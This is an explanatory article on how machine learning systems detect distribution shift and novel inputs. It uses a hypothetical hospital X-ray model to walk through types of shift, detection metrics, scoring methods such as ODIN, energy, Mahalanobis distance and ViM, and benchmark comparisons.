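# How machine learning systems detect distribution shift and novelty

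## What it means for conditions to change

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced a machine learning model's training data and the process producing the data it now receives. The model learns a rule from past examples and applies it to new cases, and the usual theory assumes that both come from the same unchanging source. Outside the laboratory, this assumption often fails because equipment, habits and diseases change while the model stays fixed after training. Detecting the change is a separate problem from building a model that still works after it. Researchers in statistics, computer vision and medicine have studied detection under many names.

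A hypothetical hospital trains a model on five years of chest X-rays, each with a few items from the patient's record, such as age and blood values. For every new patient, the model picks a diagnosis from a fixed list (no pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis) and estimates the risk that the patient will die within thirty days. Over the following year, four things change. The radiology department buys a scanner from another maker. The hospital takes in patients from a district where pneumonia is more common. A lung disease appears that nobody had described during the training years. The hospital adopts a drug that saves many pneumonia patients who would have died before.

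### Four kinds of shift

Let x stand for the input (image and record) and y for the correct answer. P(x) describes how often each input turns up, P(y) how often each answer is correct, P(y|x) how probable an answer is given the input, and P(x|y) what the inputs belonging to one answer look like. The joint probability splits in two ways:

P(x,y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term "dataset shift" for distribution shift and defines it as any difference in the joint distribution P(x,y) between training and use. The kinds of shift differ in which factor of P(x,y) changes.

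The new scanner causes **covariate shift**, in which P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The images have a different contrast and grain, but the same lungs should still get the same diagnosis. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution 3-tesla research machine, then used in clinics with younger patients and ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. They separate the effects of the two changes with a variable z, the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly. The weaker machine changes P(x|z), the way anatomy turns into an image (acquisition shift). The younger patients change P(z), the distribution of the anatomy itself (population shift).

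Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the correct rule stays the same. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) explain in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that a model trained on finite data tends to settle on a simple function that works where training inputs were plentiful, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give a toy example with a single number as input. The training inputs cluster around −2 and 2, the later ones around −1 and 1, and the true border between the classes stays at 0. More inputs now fall near 0, where a slight error in the model's learned border is most likely to cause misclassification.

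The new district is an example of **label shift**, in which P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Pneumonia is more common there but looks the same on an X-ray. Another toy example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues has two equally common classes in training, with inputs clustered around −1.5 and 1.5, and then lets one class grow to 80% of cases. An input exactly midway between the clusters used to belong to either class with probability 0.5, but now belongs to the more common class with probability 0.8. So P(y|x) changes under label shift even though neither class looks different, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) explicitly points out. Published definitions are not always careful about this. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) defines label shift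 with P(y|x) fixed, although its own method relies on a fixed P(x|y).

Some definitions also depend on whether the input causes the answer or the answer causes the input. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for the first kind of problem and "label shift" for the second. To tell them apart, Castro and colleagues ask whether the answer would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photo of a mole would change a dermatologist's visual grade but not a biopsy result, because the disease produces the picture. Pneumonia likewise produces the shadows on an X-ray, so a strict reader could object to the term "covariate shift" for the hospital's scanner. Castro and colleagues avoid this objection by allowing acquisition shift in both causal directions.

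Roschewitz and colleagues point out that the type of shift matters in practice, because a light recalibration of the model's outputs can often repair label shift but may make the model considerably worse after a scanner change. The best detection method also depends on the type of shift. With 250 mammography exams in each test batch, comparing the model's outputs caught only 25% of scanner shifts, while comparing image features caught at least 80% with any trained encoder. Comparing outputs worked better for detecting changes in how common a condition was.

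Label shift and covariate shift are harder to tell apart than to detect. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish them. When the new cases have no labels, only P(x) can be observed, and covariate shift allows P(x) to change in any way. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate how common each diagnosis has become, resample the old images to match, and compare them with the new ones again. If a difference remains, pure label shift is ruled out. Otherwise, label shift is the simpler explanation, but some covariate shift could have produced the same images.

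The new disease is a case of **semantic novelty**. There is now a correct answer that isn't on the model's list, so the model will give these patients a wrong one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* that classifiers that assume a closed list can place an unknown class in a known category with high confidence.

The new drug causes **concept drift**, a change in P(y|x). An X-ray and a set of blood values that meant a 20% risk of death last year might mean 10% now. Similarly, *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes how a model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccination would badly overestimate them afterwards. The change can be sudden, as when a vaccine arrives, or slow, like the rise in life expectancy that *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* mentions. If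 P(x) stays the same, comparing inputs cannot reveal the drift, and detecting it requires labels. In practice, a new treatment may also change P(x). *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* reports that one three-drug combination became more common in its patient records while a two-drug combination became rarer, which would change the inputs to a model that uses prescription data.

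Few authors use these four terms in exactly this way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected half a dozen names for dataset shift, including "changing environments" and "fracture points", and even found a definition of covariate shift under which P(y|x) changes. *12 Plagues of AI in Healthcare* distinguishes "virtual" drift, in the data alone, from "real" drift, in the relation the model learned. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call every change in P(y|x) "semantic shift" and include new classes in it. Concept drift and new classes need different fixes, though. Under concept drift, the right answer is still one of the model's classes and its probability needs correcting, whereas a new disease needs a new class, which adjusting the old probabilities can't add. There is still a case for merging the two, because a new class can also change the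 right answer for the same picture. Dombrowski and colleagues observe that certain patchy shadows which doctors labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards be labelled COVID-19 pneumonia.

### Unfamiliar inputs, changed streams and worse models

Someone who monitors the hospital's model may want to know whether this patient's X-ray is unlike the training data, whether the stream of patients has changed, or whether the model has become worse. The answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others, though people often treat them as a single question. The X-ray of a man with a rare metal implant is unfamiliar, even if the hospital's patients haven't changed overall. If the share of pneumonia rises from 10% to 20%, the stream has changed, but each individual X-ray still looks like thousands in the training set. The new scanner may alter every image without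 making the model less accurate. The new drug can make the risk estimates wrong even when images and blood values look the same as before.

The right response also depends on whether the question is about the stream or a single input. Dombrowski and colleagues explain that the response to drift in the stream is to retrain the model or take it out of use, while the response to a single OOD input is to set that case aside and assume the model still works. They add that drift without a loss of performance is still worth recording because it shows how far the model generalises. A *harmful shift* is a distribution shift that lowers performance by more than a stated tolerance, which the hospital chooses.

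Some definitions of drift don't separate a change in the data from a drop in performance. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) says that data drift occurs when a model underperforms because of a mismatch between development and deployment data, which leaves no term for a mismatch that doesn't reduce performance. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, takes a better approach. The researchers separately measured the change in how common the outcome was, the change in each input between the first and final year, and the drift in performance. They then retrained the model without the inputs that had changed most or weighed most in the prediction, and recalculated the drift to see how much those inputs had contributed.

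Robustness, by contrast, means performing well despite the change. A model that reads the new scanner's images as accurately as the old ones is robust to that shift, whether or not anything has detected it. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images, because the resulting features make predictions less sensitive to changes in P(x). Roschewitz and colleagues favour the same kind of training for detecting shift, because they find that its features reveal subtle scanner changes. Both can be right, because the features may carry clear traces of the scanner while the diagnosis built on them doesn't depend on those traces.

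Which changes a system should detect depends on which ones it should be able to handle. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers mostly expect a classifier to cope with covariate shift and to reject semantic novelty. On that view, a detector shouldn't reject every image from a new scanner if the model can read them. The same paper also defines OOD detection more broadly, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A cautious hospital, for example, may not want its model to judge any image from an untested scanner, even if the model might do well.

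### Anomaly, novelty, outlier and OOD detection

Five research fields study how to detect inputs that differ from familiar data, and until recently they developed largely separately. Yang and colleagues sort the fields by whether the unusual inputs differ in appearance or in class, whether the familiar data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify the familiar inputs, and whether it receives all the data at once or trains first and receives new inputs later.

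*Anomaly detection* starts from a definition of normal and flags departures from it. In factory inspection, the standard use, every part is the same product and the system looks for scratches. Even if the normal data contain several classes, the detector need not tell them apart. *Novelty detection* is similar, and many authors use the two terms interchangeably, but it focuses on new classes and treats them as material to learn from, while anomaly detection usually treats departures as possible errors or fraud. *Outlier detection* has no separate training phase. It takes a whole collection and picks out the members that differ from the majority, for instance to remove mislabelled X-rays from the hospital's archive before training a model on it.

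*Open set recognition* and *OOD detection* both require a system to classify familiar inputs correctly and reject those from unknown classes. They differ mainly in how researchers test them. In open set recognition, researchers split the classes of one dataset, so that a system trains on six of the ten handwritten digits, for example, and should reject the other four. In OOD detection, they usually take the novel inputs from another dataset, such as photographs of house numbers for a model trained on animals and vehicles. Open set researchers also discourage training on extra examples of odd inputs, a practice that OOD researchers often allow.

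These boundaries have shifted since models began to learn from images and text together. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, counted papers at leading venues that apply such models and found none labelled as open set recognition, whose benchmarks OOD researchers had taken over. The meaning of OOD also changed. CLIP, the model used in most of this work, was trained on such varied images that hardly anyone can say what lies outside its training data. An OOD input for CLIP is therefore one that fits none of the class names the user has supplied. A picture of a fox is OOD if the user lists only "cat" and "dog", even if CLIP was trained on a great many pictures of foxes. Results under this definition measure how well a model detects inputs outside the task's classes, and they are weak evidence of whether it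 can detect inputs unlike its training data.

### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each input a novelty score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The usual measure of how well the scores separate novel from familiar inputs is the **AUROC**, the probability that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one. Three novel and four familiar X-rays, for example, make twelve novel-familiar pairs. If the novel image scores higher in ten of them, the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gets 1. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing methods but not very informative about how a detector will perform at the threshold a hospital chooses.

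The **false alarm rate** is the share of unchanged inputs, batches or periods that a detector flags. A daily test with a false alarm rate of 5% will go off about eighteen times in a year without any change. Papers on OOD detection often report FPR95 instead, which has a misleading name. In the convention that Yang and colleagues describe, familiar inputs count as the "positives", so FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. The false alarm rate at that threshold is 5%, because the detector flags the remaining familiar inputs.

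For a stream, **detection delay** also matters. This is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. If the hospital switches scanners at image 2,000 and the alarm comes at image 2,140, the delay is 140. A lower threshold generally shortens the delay but produces more false alarms, so a delay is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how rare novelty is, as well as on the detector's detection and false-alarm rates. Suppose a detector catches 95% of novel X-rays and flags 5% of familiar ones, and that 1 X-ray in 1,000 is novel. Out of 100,000 X-rays, 100 are novel, and the detector catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are familiar, and it flags 4,995 of them. Staff face 5,090 alarms, of which 95, or about 1.9%, are real.

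This detector is good by the usual standard, with an AUROC of about 0.99 if the scores of novel and familiar images follow bell curves of equal width. The absence of an alarm is also informative, since only about one unflagged image in 19,000 is novel. To make half of the alarms real at the same catch rate, the hospital would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 0.1%.

If the new disease spreads until one X-ray in ten shows it, and the detector and threshold stay the same, about 68% of alarms are real and the share of images flagged rises from 5% to 14%. That rise is evidence that the incoming images have changed, and staff can see it before anyone has checked an alarm.

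## Scoring a single input with a trained classifier

The hospital can get novelty scores from its existing diagnostic model, which computes several sets of numbers to produce a diagnosis. Most detectors for single images use one of these sets and leave the model unchanged.

### From image to threshold

A neural network first turns the pixels of an X-ray into *features*, a list h of perhaps 512 numbers that summarise the image. A last layer multiplies the features by a table of weights W and adds constants b, which gives one number per diagnosis. These numbers are the *logits*, f = Wh + b, and the largest one decides the diagnosis. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

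pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Both the last layer and the softmax discard information. With 512 features and three diagnoses, the features can vary in at least 509 independent directions without changing any logit. Softmax also removes the overall level of the logits, since adding the same number to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. An image with unusual features can therefore still produce ordinary probabilities.

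The hospital needs a threshold to turn a score into a decision, and it can set one without any novel images. It scores, say, 1,000 familiar X-rays that it kept out of training and places the threshold so that the 50 highest novelty scores lie above it. The detector will then flag about 5% of familiar images, as long as they remain similar to those 1,000. Using training images instead would make the threshold too strict for new patients, because the network usually fits the images it was trained on better than new ones.

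The 5% is an average, and some classes may get far more false alarms than others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied detectors on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At the usual threshold, all of one common detector's false alarms came from 634 of the classes. In the hospital, the rate could be much higher among tuberculosis patients even if it is 5% overall.

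### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the score from which most later ones descend. It is simply the largest of the probabilities:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

A low value suggests a novel image. The network has learned to tell three diagnoses apart, and an image that shows none of the expected patterns should not score highly for any of them.

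The top probability is a poor measure of confidence if taken literally. Softmax uses the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average top probability was 91%. The AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher. A detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, since the hospital sets the threshold from the scores of familiar images.

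A more serious weakness is that the score measures how strongly the model favors one diagnosis over the others, not how familiar the X-ray is. An X-ray that could show either bacterial pneumonia or tuberculosis gets a low score even if the training set contains hundreds like it, while an X-ray of the new disease gets a high score if it resembles tuberculosis. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to find both foreign inputs and familiar inputs that the model had misclassified, so a doctor can't tell from a low score alone which of the two an X-ray is. The score also detected foreign inputs less well when they were close to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets but only 0.61 on weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

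### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, kept the top probability but changed how to compute it. Their method, ODIN, divides the logits by a number T, the *temperature*, before applying softmax:

pᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ/T)

Ordinary softmax uses a temperature T of 1, while ODIN uses temperatures as high as 1,000. Suppose a familiar X-ray of bacterial pneumonia has logits of 10 for bacterial pneumonia, 8 for tuberculosis and 0 for no pneumonia, because the two infections look alike. An X-ray of a new disease has logits of 3, 0 and 0 for the same classes. At T = 1 the top probability is 0.88 for the familiar image and 0.91 for the novel one, so the novel image wrongly scores as more familiar. At T = 1,000 the values are 0.3347 and 0.3340, which puts the images in the right order. The high temperature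 flattens all the probabilities towards one third, but the small difference that remains depends on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 6 for the familiar image and 3 for the novel one.

Liang and colleagues explain the effect with a Taylor expansion. At high temperatures the score rises with

U₁ − U₂/(2T)

where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. Familiar images tend to have a larger U₁, which helps detection. When two images have the same U₁, the familiar one also tends to have a larger U₂, which lowers its score and hurts detection. In an animal classifier, for example, the top logit for a picture of a dog may be close to the one for "cat" and far above the one for "truck". Raising T shrinks the harmful term, and above about 100 there is little of it left to remove.

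ODIN also alters the image slightly before scoring it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log MSP(x; T))

The gradient ∇ₓ gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the top probability. ODIN moves every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in that direction, then passes the altered image x̃ through the network. To a first approximation, the log of the top probability rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This sum tended to be larger for familiar images, so their scores rose more than those of unfamiliar images, and the gap between the two groups widened. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

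The perturbation requires a gradient and a second pass through the network for every X-ray, and someone has to choose T and ε. Liang and colleagues chose them using 1,000 images from each foreign dataset they then tested the method on. They report that the choice of tuning images seemed unimportant. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that foreign examples are often unavailable in advance. They would be unavailable for a disease nobody has described.

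ODIN also helped little when the new classes resembled the old ones. Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in a standard image collection and treated the other 20 as novel. ODIN reduced FPR95, the share of novel images accepted, only from 84.1% to 81.1%. For image fragments cropped from a different collection, it reduced FPR95 from 72.9% to 22.7%.

### Energy and the level of the logits

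*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to the temperature, which moves the softmax score back towards the logits, and says this led others to use the largest logit as a score. The temperature moves the score only part of the way, because it preserves the gaps between logits but still discards their overall level.

Suppose a classifier gives one X-ray the logits (2, 0, 0) and another (12, 10, 10). The exponentials for the first are 7.39, 1 and 1, so its top probability is 7.39/9.39, or about 0.79. The exponentials for the second are all larger by a factor of e¹⁰, which cancels when softmax divides by their sum, so its top probability is also 0.79. The two top probabilities would be equal at any temperature. But the second X-ray has much higher logits for every diagnosis, which might be a sign that it looks more like a chest X-ray.

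The *energy* score keeps this information. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

with an optional temperature that is 1 here. Higher energy suggests a novel image. The X-ray with logits (2, 0, 0) has an energy of −log 9.39, or about −2.2, and the one with logits (12, 10, 10) has an energy of about −12.2. The relation to softmax is exact:

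log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ fᵢ

A familiar image tends to have lower energy and a higher top logit, and these partly cancel in the softmax score. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier of animals and vehicles gave a familiar photograph a top probability of 1.0 and a photograph of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

The four invented X-rays show how much the ranking depends on the choice of score:

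| Logits | Top probability | Average gap (ODIN at high temperature, without perturbation) | Top logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 0.79 | 2 | 2 | −2.2 |
| (12, 10, 10) | 0.79 | 2 | 12 | −12.2 |
| (10, 8, 0) | 0.88 | 6 | 10 | −10.1 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 3 | 3 | −3.1 |

The image with logits (12, 10, 10) is tied for most novel by top probability and is the most familiar by energy.

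The overall level of the logits is a doubtful measure of how familiar an input is. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar images because it raises the logit of the correct answer. However, training also lowers the other logits, and for any one image the loss's upward and downward pushes on the logits sum to zero. The loss is −f_y + log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ), where y is the correct answer, and adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Training therefore directly favours a large gap between the correct logit and the others, while the overall level is a by-product of how the network computes its logits. That level may still be informative, though the loss does not require it to be.

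The evidence is mixed, which fits this doubt. On the animal and vehicle classifier, Liu and colleagues cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33% by replacing the top probability with energy, although the AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919. Across the 44 newer ImageNet networks in Müller and Hein's comparison, the average FPR95 was 53.0% for energy and 52.7% for the top probability.

Many newer methods keep an older score and change the numbers that go into it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes several. ReAct caps unusually high feature values before the network computes its logits, ASH removes or alters some feature values, and GEN replaces the top probability with a generalised entropy that measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. A change that works well on one network can work badly on others. In Müller and Hein's comparison, a version of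 ASH had the lowest FPR95 of any method on one network, at 40.6%, but averaged 90.7% across all 44 networks.

### Distance to the training data

The features contain information that the logits lack, and Lee and colleagues built their score on them. For each diagnosis i, they average the features of its training images to find a centre μᵢ. They also measure how the features spread around these centres, pooled over all diagnoses, in a single covariance matrix C. The novelty score is the squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest centre:

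d(x) = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

The matrix C⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread in its direction. Suppose two features vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An image 2 units from the centre along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1. An image 2 units from the centre along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because familiar images rarely lie that far from the centre in that direction.

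The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a multivariate bell curve, with the same shape for every class. Lee and colleagues argue that the features of a softmax classifier might be distributed this way, because the probability of each class given such features has exactly the softmax form. But other distributions can lead to the same form, so this doesn't establish the assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of each class and rejected the bell curve.

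The original method worked well only with two additions to the plain distance. On a network trained on animals and vehicles, with house numbers as the novel images, the plain distance caught 54.5% of novel images at the 95% threshold, while ODIN caught 86.6%. Lee and colleagues raised the distance method's rate to 96.4% by adding an ODIN-style perturbation and combining distances from several layers. Most later work uses only the final features.

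The distance lets staff add the new disease to the list of diagnoses without retraining the network. Once the hospital has identified the disease, they compute a centre from the first labelled cases and update C. Lee and colleagues tested this procedure, and it outperformed retraining the softmax layer.

Müller and Hein studied why the Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and badly on others. One network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet had an FPR95 of 58.2% on a set of novel photographs, while another with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%. The difference came from the length of the feature vectors, ‖h‖. If the features followed the assumed bell curves, vectors with about 1,000 entries would have almost the same length within a class. In the first network, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, and the distance grew with length whether or not an image was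 novel. Novel images with short feature vectors were therefore classed as familiar. This could happen even with a plain black image, because it activates the network only weakly.

The remedy in *Mahalanobis++* is to divide each feature vector by its own length:

ĥ = h / ‖h‖

The detector does this before it estimates the centres and the covariance, and again for each new image. The rest of the formula stays the same. Averaged over the 44 networks, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. It rose on three networks, two of which already had well-behaved lengths. On one network, the original distance failed 14 of 17 tests with simple artificial images such as noise, and the new version failed none.

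Another way to avoid the bell curve is to compare the new image directly with stored training images. Sun and colleagues also scale the features to unit length, then use the distance to the k-th closest training image as the novelty score:

rₖ(x) = ‖ĥ − ĥ₍ₖ₎‖

Here ĥ₍ₖ₎ is the scaled feature vector of that training image. The value of k was 50 for a training set of 50,000 images. With k = 1, a single odd training image could make a novel image look familiar. The method makes no assumption about the shape of a class, so tuberculosis images could form several separate clusters.

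The nearest-neighbour method depends heavily on how the network arranges its features. Sun and colleagues report that it performed poorly on the raw features of a standard classifier, but that it works when the vectors have unit length and the classes are compact. Their average FPR95 fell from 29.2% with an ordinary network to 11.1% with one trained by supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. Nearest-neighbour distance also treats all directions alike, while the Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to those in which familiar images hardly vary. That may be one reason *Mahalanobis++* did better in Müller and Hein's comparison, where the nearest-neighbour method had an average FPR95 of 48.9%.

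### ViM, a hybrid score

A distance in feature space doesn't measure how strongly the image supports any diagnosis, and a logit score can't detect oddities that the last layer discards. *ViM* (2022) combines both kinds of information by adding an artificial logit, which acts like an extra diagnosis meaning "none of these".

ViM first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the constants b drop out of the logits. It then finds the D directions along which the training features have the largest sums of squares. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) uses D = 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features and D = 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048. The features of familiar images should lie mostly within the space that the D directions span. The *residual* r is the part of a new image's features that lies outside this space.

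The length of the residual needs rescaling before it can compete with the real logits. As *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out, the scaling factor α is the average top logit of familiar images divided by their average residual length. The novelty score is the softmax probability of the artificial logit:

ViM(x) = exp(α‖r‖) / (exp(α‖r‖) + Σᵢ exp(fᵢ))

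Dividing the top and bottom by exp(α‖r‖) shows that ViM ranks images by α‖r‖ + E(x), the energy score plus a penalty for unusual features. The X-ray with logits (12, 10, 10) has an energy of about −12.2. If its artificial logit is 9, the ViM score is about 0.04. If its features lie further outside the familiar space and the artificial logit is 14, the score is about 0.85, although the logits for the three diagnoses haven't changed.

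The penalty can help only if novelty increases the residual. A new disease that combines familiar shadows in an unfamiliar way may produce almost no residual, and then ViM adds little to the energy score. In Müller and Hein's comparison, adding the residual lowered the average FPR95 from 53.0% for energy alone to 41.9% for ViM. On one network trained with contrastive learning, however, it raised FPR95 from 47.3% to 72.0%.

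### Ensembles and outlier exposure

All the scores above can work with a network that somebody else has trained. If the hospital controls the training, it has further options.

A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks with the same design, trained on the same data from different random starting points. The hospital averages their probabilities for each diagnosis and can use the highest average as its score. The networks should agree on familiar images because they were all trained on similar ones, but their answers to a novel image depend more on their starting points. Suppose three networks each give a probability of 0.9 to a different diagnosis and 0.05 to each of the other two. Each network would look confident on its own, but the average for every diagnosis is one third.

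Three networks that each gave one third to every diagnosis would produce the same average as three that confidently disagreed. To tell these cases apart, the hospital can take the entropy of the average, a measure of how evenly it spreads the probability, and subtract the average entropy of the individual networks. The difference is about 0.70 when the networks confidently disagree and 0 when they are all equally unsure. An ambiguous but familiar X-ray should give a difference closer to 0. This method takes several times as much training and computation as a single network, and the networks may not disagree about a new disease, since they were trained on the same images and can make the same mistake. Lu and colleagues describe a related method, ZODE, which avoids the extra training by using several existing pretrained models.

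*Outlier exposure* adds foreign examples to the training data. The network learns to diagnose familiar images as usual and to give every diagnosis the same probability on the foreign ones. In the form that Lu and colleagues give, training minimises

average of L(f(x), y) over familiar images + λ · average of L(U, f(x′)) over foreign images

where L is the usual classification loss, x′ is a foreign image, U is the uniform distribution (one third for each of three diagnoses) and λ sets the weight of the second term. Nobody has to say what the foreign images show, only that they are foreign. Afterwards, the detector can use the top probability as before.

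The uniform target applies to probabilities, so it can't correct the level of the logits. Foreign images with logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) incur the same loss. Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a version that acts on energy. It penalises familiar images whose energy is above one limit and foreign images whose energy is below another, in each case by the square of the difference. If the limit for foreign images were −4, the first image, with an energy of −2.2, would incur no penalty, while the second, with an energy of −12.2, would incur a penalty of about 68. Training now shapes the overall level of the logits directly, which also resolves the earlier doubt about energy.

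Liu and colleagues used a large collection of web images as the foreign examples and lowered the average FPR95 of their animal and vehicle classifier to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for ordinary outlier exposure and 33% for energy without extra training. They had removed every web image that also appeared in the classifier's own dataset. If a hospital took its foreign examples from an unchecked archive that included ordinary pneumonia, it could train its model to flag ordinary pneumonia as foreign.

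How much of this gain would hold up in practice depends on the foreign examples. Lu and colleagues report that some researchers question whether training on them defeats the purpose of OOD detection, and doubt that good results on particular datasets will carry over to real use. Photographs of dogs would teach the hospital's model little about the border between tuberculosis and a new lung disease. X-rays of known diseases that aren't on its list would be more useful. Other methods try to create examples near the border. MixOE blends familiar images with foreign ones, while VOS generates artificial outliers in sparsely populated regions of the feature space and needs no foreign images.

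## How well classifier scores work, and why they fail

Researchers compare novelty scores on benchmarks where they know which images are novel. They train a classifier on one dataset, holding back some of its images for testing. They then add images from other datasets, whose classes the classifier never learned, and calculate how well each score separates the familiar images from the novel ones.

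### How a benchmark is built

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) built several such benchmarks and tested about 40 methods on them. The largest uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and has 45,000 familiar test images. It sets aside another 5,000 familiar images, and foreign images from classes that don't appear in the test, for choosing each method's settings. Many earlier papers, including the one that introduced ODIN, chose settings using images from the foreign test sets, which makes results look better than they would be in use.

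*Near OOD* images resemble the familiar ones, and *far OOD* images plainly differ from them. CIFAR-10, for example, contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. For a classifier trained on it, photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, are near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes are far. For the hospital, an X-ray showing a new lung disease would be near and a holiday photograph would be far.

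The boundary between near and far is partly a matter of choice. ImageNet's classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort the foreign datasets by content, so they sorted them by how well detectors performed. On ImageNet, far images are therefore easier to detect by definition. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* instead uses distances between image collections to divide the foreign datasets into near, mid and far. Images of house numbers count as mid for CIFAR-10 and as far for another familiar dataset.

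Many test sets of foreign images also contain familiar things. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found one that treats "pastry dough" as foreign, although "dough" is an ImageNet class. Nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" in a larger collection shows a scuba diver, which is another ImageNet class. A detector that correctly accepts such a picture is scored as wrong. The three researchers built a cleaner set of 31,807 images from 637 classes, drawn from the same collection as ImageNet so that the images would differ from ImageNet's in class but hardly in style.

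Careful selection cannot always settle whether an input belongs to a new class. A cat is a new class for a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. But if the network has in effect learned to tell animals from vehicles, the cat is only an unusual example of a class it has learned.

### Scores on near and far images

The table gives the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues measured for six scores, using ordinary convolutional networks.

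| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH, which removes or alters some feature values, is the best of the six on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Nearest-neighbour distance leads on near images for CIFAR-10 but does worse than the top probability on near images for ImageNet. None of the 40 methods leads on every benchmark. On near images for ImageNet, even ASH scores 0.782, which means it puts more than one pair in five in the wrong order.

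Part of the newer scores' advantage comes from differences in style between datasets. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared nine scores across 13 convolutional networks. On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet, ASH, one of the newer scores, reached an AUROC of 0.901, compared with 0.846 for the top probability, a method from 2016. On their own cleaner dataset, ASH fell to 0.795, just below the top probability at 0.798. The best of the nine scores reached 0.807 there, less than 0.01 above the top probability.

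They also tested whether the scores rate new classes as more novel than altered pictures of familiar ones. Given a photograph of a new kind of object and a sketch of a familiar kind, the top probability rated the photograph as more novel only 46% of the time, and nearest-neighbour distance did so only 26% of the time. Even a small change to an image could change its score a lot. ViM rated one photograph of an ostrich as more familiar than 99% of the foreign images. After the researchers zoomed in on it, the classifier still identified the ostrich with 98% confidence, but ViM rated it as more familiar than only 62% of the foreign images.

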